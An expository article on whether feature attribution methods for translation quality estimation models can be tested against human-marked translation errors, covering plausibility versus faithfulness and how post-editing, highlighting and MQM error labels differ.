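# Testing Feature Attribution Methods Against Known Translation Errors

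## Background: translation quality models and feature attribution

A feature attribution method takes one output of a neural network and scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to that output. For text, the parts are usually words. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, all hard to check because nobody knows which words the network used. Machine translation offers one possible check, because some neural networks rate translations and bilingual people can mark the words that a translation gets wrong. An experimenter can apply an attribution method to a low rating and see whether the highest scores fall on the marked words.

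A machine translation system translated a Romanian sentence as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". A human translator would write "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians." The machine translation names the country instead of its army and leaves it unclear who was retreating. Three annotators rated it below perfect and marked the words that accounted for their rating. All three marked "withdrawal", two marked "Austria" and "in", and one marked "20" and "August". *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) prints these marks next to the word scores that one competing team extracted from a neural rating model. The two highest scores fall on "Austria" and "withdrawal", which looks like a good explanation of the model's rating. Determining whether it is one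 is harder and requires some background on both the model and the method.

### Quality estimation

Quality estimation means predicting how good a machine translation is from the source and the translation, without a reference translation. Ranasinghe, Orăsan and Mitkov (2020), in *TransQuest*, list its commercial uses as choosing between the outputs of several translation engines and deciding whether a translation can be used as it is, needs correction, or should be discarded so that a human can translate the text from scratch.

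The prediction comes in two forms, as described in *DirectQE* (2021). Given a source sentence and a translation of $n$ words, a word-level system outputs $n$ labels, each either OK or BAD, while a sentence-level system outputs one number for the whole translation. Word labels cost more to collect because a bilingual expert has to go through every sentence in detail. This is a large part of why people want to get word-level information out of models trained only on sentence scores.

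The meaning of a sentence score depends on how it was collected, and two kinds are most common. In direct assessment (DA), a person rates the whole translation from 0 to 100. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a dataset that much of the later work uses, defines a score of 10 or less as an incorrect translation, 30 to 50 as one with major mistakes, 70 to 90 as one that closely preserves the meaning of the source, and above 90 as perfect. Three professional translators rated each sentence. If their scores differed by more than 30 points, another rater replaced the most divergent score. The organisers then standardised each rater's scores (subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by the standard deviation) and averaged them, so that severe and generous raters count equally.

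The other kind is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate. A translator corrects the machine's sentence, and software counts the fewest word edits needed to turn the machine's version into the corrected one, then divides that count by the sentence's length. A higher HTER means a worse translation.

DA and HTER can differ sharply in how they rate the same translation. In *MLQE-PE*, the English sentence "He wakes up in a cage, and enjoys rubbing the rusted bars" is translated into Chinese with the man rubbing a rusted pub. Raters gave the translation a DA of 33 because the mistake ruins the sense, but its HTER is only 0.33 because the repair is small. Another translation, of a sentence about two fighters who knock each other unconscious, keeps the meaning in stiff, literal Chinese. It has a DA of 73 but an HTER of 1.00, because the translator rewrote practically everything. Across whole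 test sets, the correlation between the two scores ranges from −0.76 for Romanian–English to −0.14 for English–Japanese, where −1 would be perfect agreement. Attributions therefore have to explain different things depending on which score the model was trained on. One wrong noun may account for nearly all of a low DA score, while a clumsy but harmless phrase can worsen HTER as much as a serious mistake does.

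### Inside a sentence-level quality model

Most of the relevant quality models from 2020 to 2022 share one design, of which TransQuest is typical. It starts from XLM-R, a multilingual transformer trained to fill in hidden words in 2.5 terabytes of web text in about a hundred languages. The source and the translation go in as one sequence, with a separator between them and a special marker at the front. XLM-R computes a vector for every item in the sequence, and a small output layer turns the vector at the front marker, which summarises the whole pair, into a score. Training adjusts all the weights, including those of XLM-R, to reduce the average squared difference between the computed scores and the human ones. The 7,000 sentence pairs per language pair in the DA data were enough for this training. TransQuest won the sentence-level DA competition at the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation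 (WMT) in every language pair.

Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras (2022), in *Translation Error Detection as Rationale Extraction*, rebuilt the design on a smaller version of XLM-R to test attribution methods. Their models' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.84 for Romanian–English, but only 0.66 for Estonian–English and Nepali–English. An attribution method applied to the weaker models will quite often explain a score that is wrong.

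XLM-R processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be one token, while a rare name may be split into several. Attribution methods can therefore produce separate scores for parts of a word. Since annotators mark whole words, researchers must choose how to combine these scores.

Each token starts as a vector that encodes only the token's identity and position. A stack of layers, twelve in the smaller version, then rewrites these vectors. The vector at a given position after a given layer is a hidden state. In the later layers, the hidden state at the position of "pub" can carry information about "bars" in the source sentence. Detecting the error requires this information, because "pub" is wrong only as a translation of "bars". Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras therefore argue that attribution to the input tokens themselves is unlikely to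 find translation errors, and they compute attributions to hidden states instead.

The rewriting works by attention. In each layer, position $i$ receives a weighted sum of vectors $v_j$ computed from all the positions $j$ in the sequence:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \geq 0, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1.$$

The numbers $\alpha_{ij}$ are the attention weights. Each layer has several attention heads that compute these mixtures in parallel, each with its own weights. Some researchers use the weights as importance scores because they set how much of each position goes into the mixture. However, by the tenth layer, the vector at position 7 is already a blend of the whole sequence, so a large weight on position 7 need not mean that word 7 plays a large role.

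Newer quality models build on large language models. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes two from Google Translate, both based on the open-weight model Gemma 3. MetricX-25 computes a sentence score. Its training data combine DA ratings with scores from MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme in which experts mark error spans and label their type and severity. GemSpanEval instead writes out the error spans directly. Finding errors remains much harder than scoring sentences. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the best automatic systems in WMT's 2025 evaluation matched the marked characters with an F1 score (a balance of errors found and false alarms) of only 9 to 13 percent, while human annotators reached 47 percent. Even the human score is low, which is a reason for caution about treating human error marks as an answer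 key.

### Feature attribution

Write the source sentence as a sequence of tokens $x^S = (x^S_1, \ldots, x^S_{|S|})$, the translation as $x^T = (x^T_1, \ldots, x^T_{|T|})$, and the quality model as a function $M$ that computes a score $\hat{y} = M(x^S, x^T)$. A feature attribution method takes the model and this one pair of sentences and returns a vector

$$a = (a_1, \ldots, a_{|S|+|T|}),$$

with one number for each source token and each target token. After merging the fragments, this comes to one number per word. The numbers concern this prediction only. The same word may get a high number in one sentence and a low one in the next.

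A higher quality score means a better translation, so an error should lower the score, and a method that reports contributions to the score will give errors negative values. The Eval4NLP organisers flipped the sign of one of their baselines so that high values would indicate errors.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, groups feature attribution methods by how they compute each word's score. Perturbation methods delete or replace words and measure the change in the output. Gradient methods compute how steeply the output changes with each input vector. The best known of these, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along a line from an empty input to the real one. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around the given sentence. Shapley methods, such as SHAP, average a word's contribution over many combinations of the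 other words. Another group uses attention weights.

Since the vector covers both sentences, an explanation can also highlight words in the source. In one Estonian–English example from Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras, the correct translation is "Evald cannot believe that Pille is so attached to her", but the machine translated the two names as "You" and "Pilate". Integrated gradients gave high attribution scores to both wrong words and to "Evald" and "Pille" in the Estonian.

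### Plausibility and faithfulness

One might want at least two things from such a vector, plausibility and faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which can be measured by how well it agrees with the reasons a person would give. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model relied on.

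Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented case to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In it, a system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon find the first kind of explanation more convincing, so they trust the model in the right places and make better decisions. The explanations even look sensible on correct answers, but by construction they contain nothing about how the model reached its answer. In their more serious example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

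The Serbian sentence can illustrate the same point. Suppose a quality model has learned a crude rule that lowers the score of any translation containing a numeral. A method that highlights "withdrawal" would then agree with all three annotators but be wrong about the model. Most people would think a method had failed if it highlighted "20", even though it would be right about the model.

From this, Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules relevant to any test that uses human error marks. The first is that people should not judge faithfulness, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. The second is that a test of faithfulness should not use human-provided gold labels, because these express what the model *should* have done. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras accordingly present their comparison with error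 labels as a benchmark for plausibility. Researchers disagree about how much such a comparison can measure beyond plausibility.

### Why the methods disagree

Attribution methods often disagree, so the choice between them matters. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) applied five methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, to 500 examples from each of five language datasets and compared the resulting word rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.43 on an older recurrent network and 0.11 on DistilBERT, a small transformer. Agreement was also lower for pairs of sentences than for single sentences, which is a concern for quality estimation, where the input is always a pair. The follow-up, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), found at least moderate agreement on DistilBERT only between methods where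 one builds on the other.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found much the same on a recurrent network that sorts news by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words held the same rank in both lists. Of 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 said they often ran into such conflicts. In a separate study, practitioners who were asked how they settle these conflicts mostly relied on a favourite method or said they did not know.

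Much of the disagreement between attribution methods arises because they measure different things. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method involves choices about what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare the input with, and how to move between the two. In one of their examples, the model is $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, with a single feature whose value is 1. The slope at that point is about 0.034, so a method that uses the local slope gives the feature little importance. Setting the feature to 0 would lower the output by 0.993, so a method that compares with zero attributes almost the entire output to it. Both numbers are correct. The comparison value, or baseline, also matters within a single method, and *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that a relevant feature can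 become irrelevant under another baseline.

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on random strings of full stops and commas with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so over many strings the top-scored token should have fallen evenly on all twenty positions. With one of the two networks, the plain gradient method's top-scored tokens were concentrated at the start of the string. Those from integrated gradients were spread more evenly over the positions but were more often full stops than commas. The network and its random starting weights also contribute to these patterns, but the methods differed on the same network, so some of the bias must come from the methods.

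### Why the model cannot settle it

It is hard to check directly whether an attribution is faithful to the model, even though anyone can inspect the model's weights and run it as often as they like. There are hundreds of millions of weights, and they contain no list of the words that mattered. According to Sun, researchers therefore judge faithfulness by proxies, which rest on different assumptions and give results that vary with the task and the model.

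The most common proxy is erasure, which assumes that deleting the words with the highest attribution scores should change the output a great deal, while keeping only those words should hardly change it. But a sentence with words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. This is a particular problem in quality estimation because removing a word usually makes a translation worse, and a good quality model should lower its score whether or not that word affected the original rating. Retraining the model on the shortened sentences avoids the unfamiliar input but tests a different model. The proxies also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey report earlier work in which the method that ranked first by one measure often ranked last by another.

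Theory does not single out a method to trust either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider methods with two properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output for a baseline input, and the attributions for a sum of two models equal the sum of the attributions for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. The paper proves that, for reasonably flexible models, such methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. This does not show that they fail on any particular quality model, but it does mean that methods with these properties still need to be tested.

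Taking a majority vote among attribution methods is also unreliable, since several of them may share a flaw. Neely and colleagues reject agreement as a measure of quality, except when a ranking is correlated with a ground truth. Krishna and colleagues point out that no such ground truth exists for most models in real use.

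## Why known error locations can test an explanation

In a 2021 preprint, revised and published in 2022, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras proposed using the wrong words in a translation as a stand-in for the words that a quality model used.

### The argument

Laid out in steps, their reasoning is:

1. People lower their rating of a translation because of the errors in it.
2. A quality model that predicts those ratings well relies on the same errors.
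3. Bilingual annotators can locate the errors.
4. A good explanation of a low predicted score should therefore give its highest attributions to the words that annotators marked.

The argument concerns low scores because a perfect translation has no errors to highlight. For their main results, Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras kept only translations that people had rated below 70 out of 100, which under the rating guidelines means they contain some error. They "argue" for the conclusion in the preprint but "hypothesize" it in the published version. "Hypothesize" fits better because steps 1 to 3 are all empirical claims that could be false. The conclusion also depends on taking "good" to mean faithful.

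The claim about human ratings comes from *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), which starts from the premise that any score for a translation rests implicitly on noticing errors and other imperfections. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) provide some experimental support in *Error Span Annotation*. They replaced part of some English–German translations with random words, and the average rating fell from 79.5 to 52.6 out of 100, with the intact version scoring higher in 86 percent of cases. Random words are hard to overlook, though, so this is weak evidence about small mistakes.

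The claim would be false if raters marked translations down for things that are not errors. Freitag and colleagues found a likely case of this in a human translation that linguists had paraphrased as freely as they could. Professional translators ranked it above every machine translation, but the raters at WMT, a mix of researchers and translators, had ranked it last of ten. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less expert raters prefer literal wording. The ratings in MLQE-PE come from professionals, which reduces this risk. But even professionals' ratings of individual segments correlated with other professionals' error marks at a Kendall's tau of only about 0.5.

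The argument depends most on the claim about the model, which has the least direct support. The main evidence for it is that the Romanian–English model's scores closely track human ratings, which seems hard to do without detecting mistakes. However, a model can be accurate for reasons that would make no sense to a person. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64 percent of all cases, and in 68 percent of those it had originally answered correctly.

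A quality model might take a similar shortcut with rare words. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras found that when their models gave a low score, the highest attributions tended to fall on words that were rare in the translation system's training data. Rare words are probably harder to translate, so a model could predict ratings partly from rarity, without checking whether the translation is right. We can't tell from this finding whether the models do this, because it relies on the attributions themselves. There is also evidence that metrics don't rely fully on errors. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Machine Translation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which standard metrics often missed wrong names and numbers.

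Annotators can locate errors, but not reliably. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that they have to decide both whether there is an error and where it begins and ends. In the experiment by Kocmi and colleagues, annotators marked the random words only 56 percent of the time, and a separate group with MQM experience marked them 76 percent of the time. The ratings reflected these errors more reliably than the marks did, so people can evidently take an error into account without marking it. When annotators repeated the task two months later, only 29 percent of their marks overlapped with their earlier ones.

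Some errors have no location in the translation. The Eval4NLP organisers give the example of a system that leaves out an article ("a" or "the") when translating from Russian into English, so there is no word to highlight. Other errors become apparent only from neighbouring sentences, as *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes, and a quality model that reads one sentence at a time cannot react to them. Haphazard labelling mistakes pull every method's score towards chance, which makes the test less sensitive but need not favour any method. Systematic gaps in the labels are worse because, if a model reacts to a missing word, a method that correctly reveals this may get no credit.

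### What a high or low score can mean

If the annotators have marked the right words, an attribution method's score depends on whether the model relied on the errors and whether the attribution is faithful, both of which are unknown.

The sentence "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal" has ten words, and a majority of annotators marked three of them: "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal". An explanation can be scored by recall at top-K, which here is the share of the three marked words that are among the three highest-scored words. If word scores are random, each marked word has a 3 in 10 chance of being in the top three, so the expected recall is 0.30.

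If the model relied on exactly the three marked words, a faithful attribution ranks them highest and has a recall of 1.00. An unfaithful attribution ranks at least one other word above a marked word, which lowers its recall. Arbitrary scores give a recall of 0.30 on average.

Now suppose the model has learned only the crude rule that a numeral lowers the score. A faithful attribution puts "20" first and gives the other nine words zero. If ties are broken at random, two of those nine words fill the remaining places in the top three. Since three of the nine are marked, the expected number of marked words found is $2 \times 3/9 = 2/3$, and the expected recall is

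$$\frac{2/3}{3} = \frac{2}{9} \approx 0.22.$$

An unfaithful attribution for this model could have any recall. Recall averages 0.30 if the attribution scores are arbitrary, but reaches 1.00 if the method finds the errors in a way unrelated to how the model computed its score.

| | Attribution is faithful | Attribution is not faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on the errors** | 1.00 | Below 1.00; 0.30 on average if arbitrary |
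| **Model relies on the numeral** | 0.22 on average | 0.30 on average if arbitrary; up to 1.00 if the method finds errors another way |

A low score can therefore mean that the attribution is wrong about the model, or that it is right about a model that relied on something else. Real results have the same ambiguity. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras also report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen error word is scored above a randomly chosen correct word. Random scores give an AUC of 0.50. Integrated gradients reached 0.75 for Romanian–English but only 0.66 for Estonian–English. The Estonian–English model also predicted human ratings less well, so it may have relied less on errors. Integrated gradients may instead have described that model less accurately.

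A method can also score well in practice without being faithful, as one of the comparison methods shows. This "glass-box" method takes the probability that the translation system gave to each word and treats improbable words as likely errors. It does not use the quality model, so it cannot explain that model's score. It still reached an AUC of 0.74 for Romanian–English, almost level with integrated gradients, and 0.69 for Estonian–English, higher than every attribution method in the experiment.

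Integrated gradients, unlike the glass-box method, works only from the quality model and doesn't use the human marks, so any match with them arguably comes from the model. Ju and colleagues accept that such a match can reflect the model's reasoning, but it can also reflect information in the model that plays no part in its score. XLM-R learned a great deal about both languages before anyone trained it to rate translations, and the output layer may leave much of that unused. This objection applies especially to attention weights, because they stay the same whatever the output layer does with the final vector.

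Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use human annotations to compare attribution methods quantitatively. This conclusion is too strong if there is separate evidence that a model relies on the errors, such as from tests with planted errors. A low score would then be evidence against the method, provided the labels are sound. Without such evidence, the test may even rank methods in the wrong order. For the model with the numeral rule, for example, a faithful method averages 0.22, while an unfaithful method that finds errors can reach 1.00.

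The reasoning can also become circular. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras use the match between attributions and errors to study how far quality models rely on the same information as people, which assumes that the attributions are faithful. Using the match to grade attribution methods assumes that the models rely on the errors, and a single comparison cannot establish both assumptions.

The table simplifies faithfulness by treating it as all or nothing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the choice of definition can also change which of two explanations counts as more faithful.

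### How translation errors differ from human rationales

Researchers had compared explanations with human rationales before, mostly in text classification. Rationales are the parts of a text that people highlight to justify its label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) collected them for film reviews in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. Annotators highlighted phrases that gave a reason to see the film, such as "the romance was enchanting", or to avoid it.

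The highlights were meant to help train a classifier, and they raised its accuracy from 88.5 to 92.2 percent. Training did not require every relevant phrase, so annotators were told they need not go out of their way to mark everything. One annotator averaged five highlights per review and another eleven. The highlights make a poor answer key, because a method loses credit for highlighting a relevant phrase that the annotator skipped.

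In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) brought together seven datasets with rationales, including the film reviews, a fact-checking dataset and reports of clinical trials. To reduce skipped evidence, they had people mark all the supporting evidence in at least part of the test data for three of the datasets.

The labels in these datasets are categories, whereas a quality model computes a number, which errors can lower by different amounts. In the scoring scheme of Freitag and colleagues, the penalty is usually 5 points for a major error, 1 for most minor errors, and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. If a model has learned to weigh errors in this way, a faithful attribution should give major errors more weight than minor ones, but binary error labels don't distinguish between them.

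A translation error, like the "pub" that should have been "bars", is an error only in relation to the source and the context, so no list of suspicious words would catch it. By contrast, "enchanting" is praise in almost any film review, so an attribution method could do well there by picking out words of praise. Translation is therefore a demanding test. Jacovi and Goldberg note that methods which score individual words assume that each part of the input contributes independently. Here the model has to react to a combination of words, and the method must divide the effect among them.

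Error marking is also an established professional task, not one researchers invented to test explanations. The MQM scheme came out of European Union projects that ran from 2012 to 2018, and Freitag and colleagues published expert error marks for more than 100,000 translated segments. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that professional translators marked errors in a dataset of nearly 50,000 machine translations for WMT's 2024 evaluation. The annotators were judging translation systems, so they had no reason to favour any kind of explanation.

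Part of this advantage disappears when researchers collect marks specially for the test. The Eval4NLP organisers asked annotators to highlight the words that explained the rating they had just given, much as Zaidan and colleagues did with film reviews. The translation marks are also no more consistent than other rationales. Agreement on words in the translations, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.45 to 0.67 across the four language pairs. Agreement ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 across the six ERASER datasets with agreement figures, although some of those figures compare annotators with a majority vote that included their own.

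### What the original claim covers

Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras mainly wanted to find translation errors without training a model on word labels. They chose a few popular attribution methods to see whether this could work and did not set out to rank them. Faithfulness hardly matters for finding errors, and they proposed their benchmark for plausibility only.

Leiter and colleagues likewise distinguish between uses of explanations. If a metric performs well and experts find its explanations plausible, the explanations can help people correct translations or label errors faster. A developer looking for faults in the metric needs faithful explanations. DeYoung and colleagues also score faithfulness separately from agreement with human rationales.

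Besides assessing plausibility, the Eval4NLP organisers hoped to show how evaluation systems arrive at their predictions and how closely this process matches human reasoning. That requires faithful explanations, but the competition did not test for faithfulness. Leiter and colleagues, who include all five organisers, later listed the lack of faithfulness tests as a limitation of this line of work.

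The error labels are a ground truth for where the errors are, within the limits of human marking, but not for what the model used.

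## Where the error labels come from

Researchers get error labels from three kinds of human work. In post-editing, a translator corrects the machine's sentence and software finds the words that changed. In highlighting, annotators rate a translation and mark the words that account for the rating. In MQM annotation, experts mark error spans, which software then converts to word labels. All three methods produce one binary label per word, but the labels can differ a great deal for the same sentence.

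### Post-editing

Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras used the labels in *MLQE-PE*. For this dataset, translators corrected each machine translation without seeing its DA ratings. Most of them were professionals, although paid editors from the community of Unbabel, a translation company, corrected the English–German and English–Chinese sentences. Software then derived the labels in four steps:

1. A program called Tercom finds the smallest set of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the machine's sentence into the corrected one.
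2. A word of the machine translation that survives gets the label OK. A deleted or replaced word gets BAD.
3. Each gap between words, and the gap at either end, gets BAD if the translator inserted something there and OK otherwise.
4. A second program, SimAlign, matches the source words with the machine's words. A source word gets BAD if it has no counterpart or if the translator removed its counterpart.

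An English–German example in *OpenKiwi* (2019), which presents a software toolkit for quality estimation, has a corrected version of 12 words that required 4 insertions, 1 deletion and 3 replacements. Its HTER is therefore

$$\frac{4 + 1 + 3}{12} \approx 0.67.$$

Only the deletion and the replacements affect words in the machine translation, so four words get the label BAD. The insertions appear only in the gap labels.

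The procedure can label many correct words as errors when a translator reorders a sentence. One machine translation was "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal", which the translator changed to "On 20 August, the Serbian troops began pursuing the retreating Austrians." In MLQE-PE, all ten words of the machine translation are labelled BAD, including "Serbian", "troops", "20" and "August", which the translator kept. The Eval4NLP organisers explain that the software did not count moving a phrase as an edit.

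This can happen because two solutions tie at 12 edits. The first keeps "Serbian", "troops" and "pursuing". It inserts "On 20 August, the" at the front (five edits, including the comma), replaces "started" (one edit), and turns the last six words into "the retreating Austrians" with three replacements and three deletions (six edits). The second replaces all ten words and inserts two more. The labels match the second solution, which keeps none of the original words. If moving "on 20 August" to the front had counted as a single edit, seven edits would have been enough, and only "started", "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal" would have been BAD.

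Even then, "started" would count as an error only because the translator preferred "began". Yang, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation from Human Judgement*, measured how common such labels are. They took the English–German and English–Chinese sentences from MLQE-PE and asked people with translation degrees to mark the words that distorted the meaning or broke the grammar, ignoring synonyms and punctuation. The annotators did not see the corrections. Two people marked each sentence, and if they disagreed, the sentence went to new pairs until one pair agreed.

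Under the stricter standard, the share of words labeled BAD in the training data fell from 28 to 10 percent for German and from 54 to 17 percent for Chinese. Among 1,000 validation sentences, the number with no BAD words rose from 78 to 468 for German and from 5 to 499 for Chinese. So at least 42 percent of the German sentences with a post-editing error, and about half of the Chinese ones, had no error under the stricter standard.

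In one of these, the machine had correctly translated "It is happy for me to be asked to speak here" into Chinese. The translator moved the part about being happy to the end and changed "asked" to "invited", which caused the words for "I", "very" and "happy" to be labeled BAD. Post-editing labels can also miss part of an error. When the machine wrote that someone was "bumped" on a hook instead of impaled on it, the annotators marked the whole clause, but the software marked only fragments because some of the words matched the correction.

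Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras acknowledge that post-editing labels do not always correspond to errors. They chose MLQE-PE because it had enough word labels to train a supervised model for comparison and gave access to the translation systems. They used only sentences rated below 70, which probably helps because it removes good translations that the translator merely polished. In the remaining sentences, the error rate was 0.35 for Romanian–English, 0.36 for Estonian–English and 0.66 for Nepali–English. They also had to exclude sentences whose words all have the same label, because any ranking of the words would be equally good. The sentence about the Serbian troops would be useless for the test with its post-editing labels.

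*IndicQE-APE* (2026), a benchmark for translation between English and Indian languages, reuses the dataset's Nepali and Sinhala data, with Estonian as a control. The benchmark lists word labels, MQM spans and explanations as separate kinds of annotation.

### Highlighted rationales

For their 2021 competition, the Eval4NLP organisers wanted labels more reliable than those from post-editing and cheaper than expert error annotation. They took 1,000 Romanian–English and 1,000 Estonian–English translations from MLQE-PE and added 1,180 Russian–German and 1,410 German–Chinese ones.

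Annotators first rated each translation with a slider that did not display numbers. Unless they considered the translation perfect, they then highlighted the wrong words that explained their rating and the source words that caused the errors. Under the guidelines, they had to highlight all the words needed to justify the rating and no others.

Three people annotated each Romanian and Estonian sentence, and up to four annotated the others. Most were professional translators or students of linguistics and translation, but the German–Chinese annotators studied computer science. A word counts as an error if a majority of annotators highlighted it. When the number of annotators was even, the organisers gave more weight to those who agreed more with the rest. The annotation cost about 4,000 euros, which is less than one euro per sentence. The test excludes perfect translations because they have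 no highlights, leaving 665 Romanian–English sentences and 718 Estonian–English ones.

The labels for the sentence about the Serbian troops depend heavily on the rule for producing them:

| Rule | Words labelled as errors |
|---|---|
| Post-editing, as in MLQE-PE | All ten |
| Post-editing, if moving a phrase counted as one edit | started, Austria, in, withdrawal |
| Highlighted by at least one of three annotators | Austria, 20, August, in, withdrawal |
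| Highlighted by a majority (the official labels) | Austria, in, withdrawal |
| Highlighted by all three | withdrawal |

Highlighting produces fewer error labels than post-editing on the same translations. The error rate is 0.13 with highlighting and 0.22 with post-editing for Romanian–English, and 0.18 and 0.26 for Estonian–English. The difference comes entirely from how people and software labelled the translations.

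Highlights suit the test better in principle, because the argument for the test concerns the reasons behind a rating, and the person who gave the rating highlighted those reasons. However, the quality models in the competition learned from other people's ratings, mostly those in MLQE-PE. The highlights therefore show why one group would mark a translation down, while the models learned to predict another group's ratings.

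### MQM spans

*Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022) describes how the organisers converted MQM error spans into word labels for English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English. They labelled every word inside a span BAD, whatever the type or severity of the error, and every other word OK. The test sets have about 500 sentences per language pair.

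The experts did not have to explain a rating, so they could mark errors that would hardly have affected a rating. They may also have left some errors unmarked because, as Yang and colleagues point out, the MQM scheme from which WMT took its data limits annotators to five errors per segment. If a segment has more than five, a method could lose credit for highlighting a real error that was left unmarked.

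The explanation task at WMT 2022 used all three sources of labels: post-editing for five language pairs, MQM for three, and highlighting for English–Yoruba. If a method scores well on Czech and badly on German, it may therefore work less well for German, or it may agree better with what translators change than with what experts mark. Averaging its scores over the nine pairs would mix three definitions of an error.

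### Missing words

An omission leaves nothing in the translation to mark, and each source of labels deals with this differently. MLQE-PE labels the gaps between words to show where something is missing, but attribution methods do not score gaps. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras compared attributions only with the labels of words in the translation, so a missing word counted as an error only if the translator also changed a word next to it.

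In the Eval4NLP data, annotators highlighted the source words that the machine had failed to translate, so a method can earn credit for identifying an omission, but only in the separate evaluation of source words. Annotators highlighted invented content only in the translation, since it has no counterpart in the source.

Zerva and colleagues dropped both gap and source labels. Instead, they marked the word to the right of an omission as the error, and added an end marker to every translation to carry the label when the last words are missing. Every omission can therefore be labeled in the translation, but the label usually falls on a correct word. For example, the sentence about the Serbian troops lacks "the" at the start. If an annotator marked this as an omission, "Serbian" would be labeled BAD. A quality model might well lower its score because of the missing article, but a faithful attribution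 would not necessarily fall on "Serbian" rather than "troops".

### Lost severity

Binary labels don't show how serious an error is. Mistranslating "bars" as a pub produced few BAD words, while the stiff but accurate translation about the two fighters probably has many. MQM annotators record severity, but converting their annotations to binary labels discards it.

Suppose one method ranks "withdrawal" first and another ranks "in" first, and both rank the remaining marked words next. Both get full credit under the majority labels, even if "withdrawal" affected the model's output far more.

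The Eval4NLP organisers suggest reading the number of annotators who highlighted a word as an indirect sign of severity, since everyone should notice the most serious errors. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a study of how error highlights affect professional translators, applies the same idea to corrections. It labels text that two of three translators changed as a minor error and text that all three changed as a major one.

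Counts are a rough guide at best. "In" and "withdrawal" belong to the same mistake, so their counts of two and three probably differ because the annotators disagreed about where the error began. People also miss serious errors. In the experiment by Kocmi and colleagues, they missed many of the random words.

### How far annotators agree

If two annotators mark words at random and each marks 13 percent of them, they will still agree on $0.13^2 + 0.87^2 \approx 77$ percent of the words, mostly because both leave them unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $P_a$ is the share of words on which two annotators agree and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

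$$\kappa = \frac{P_a - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Annotator agreement (kappa) on the Eval4NLP highlights ranges from 0.42 for Estonian source words to 0.67 for the English words in Romanian–English. The organisers compare this with 0.25 to 0.34 for MQM and conclude that highlighting is more consistent and less work.

The MQM and Eval4NLP agreement figures are not directly comparable. The MQM figures come from Lommel, Popović and Burchardt's *Assessing Inter-Annotator Agreement for Translation Error Annotation*, in which three to five professional translators marked 150 sentences in each of four language pairs. The paper calculates kappa over error types, so it counts a disagreement if one translator called a word a mistranslation and another called it a terminology error, although both would have produced the same BAD label. Most of the sentences also needed only one to three edits, whereas the Eval4NLP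 translations included very bad ones. If the MQM marks were converted to binary labels, agreement might be considerably higher than 0.34.

Annotators who highlight errors do not always agree well either. For English–Yoruba, Zerva and colleagues trained graduate students with an adapted version of the Eval4NLP guidelines, and kappa was only 0.38. The students' ratings of whole sentences also agreed less than those of any Eval4NLP group, with a correlation of 0.49.

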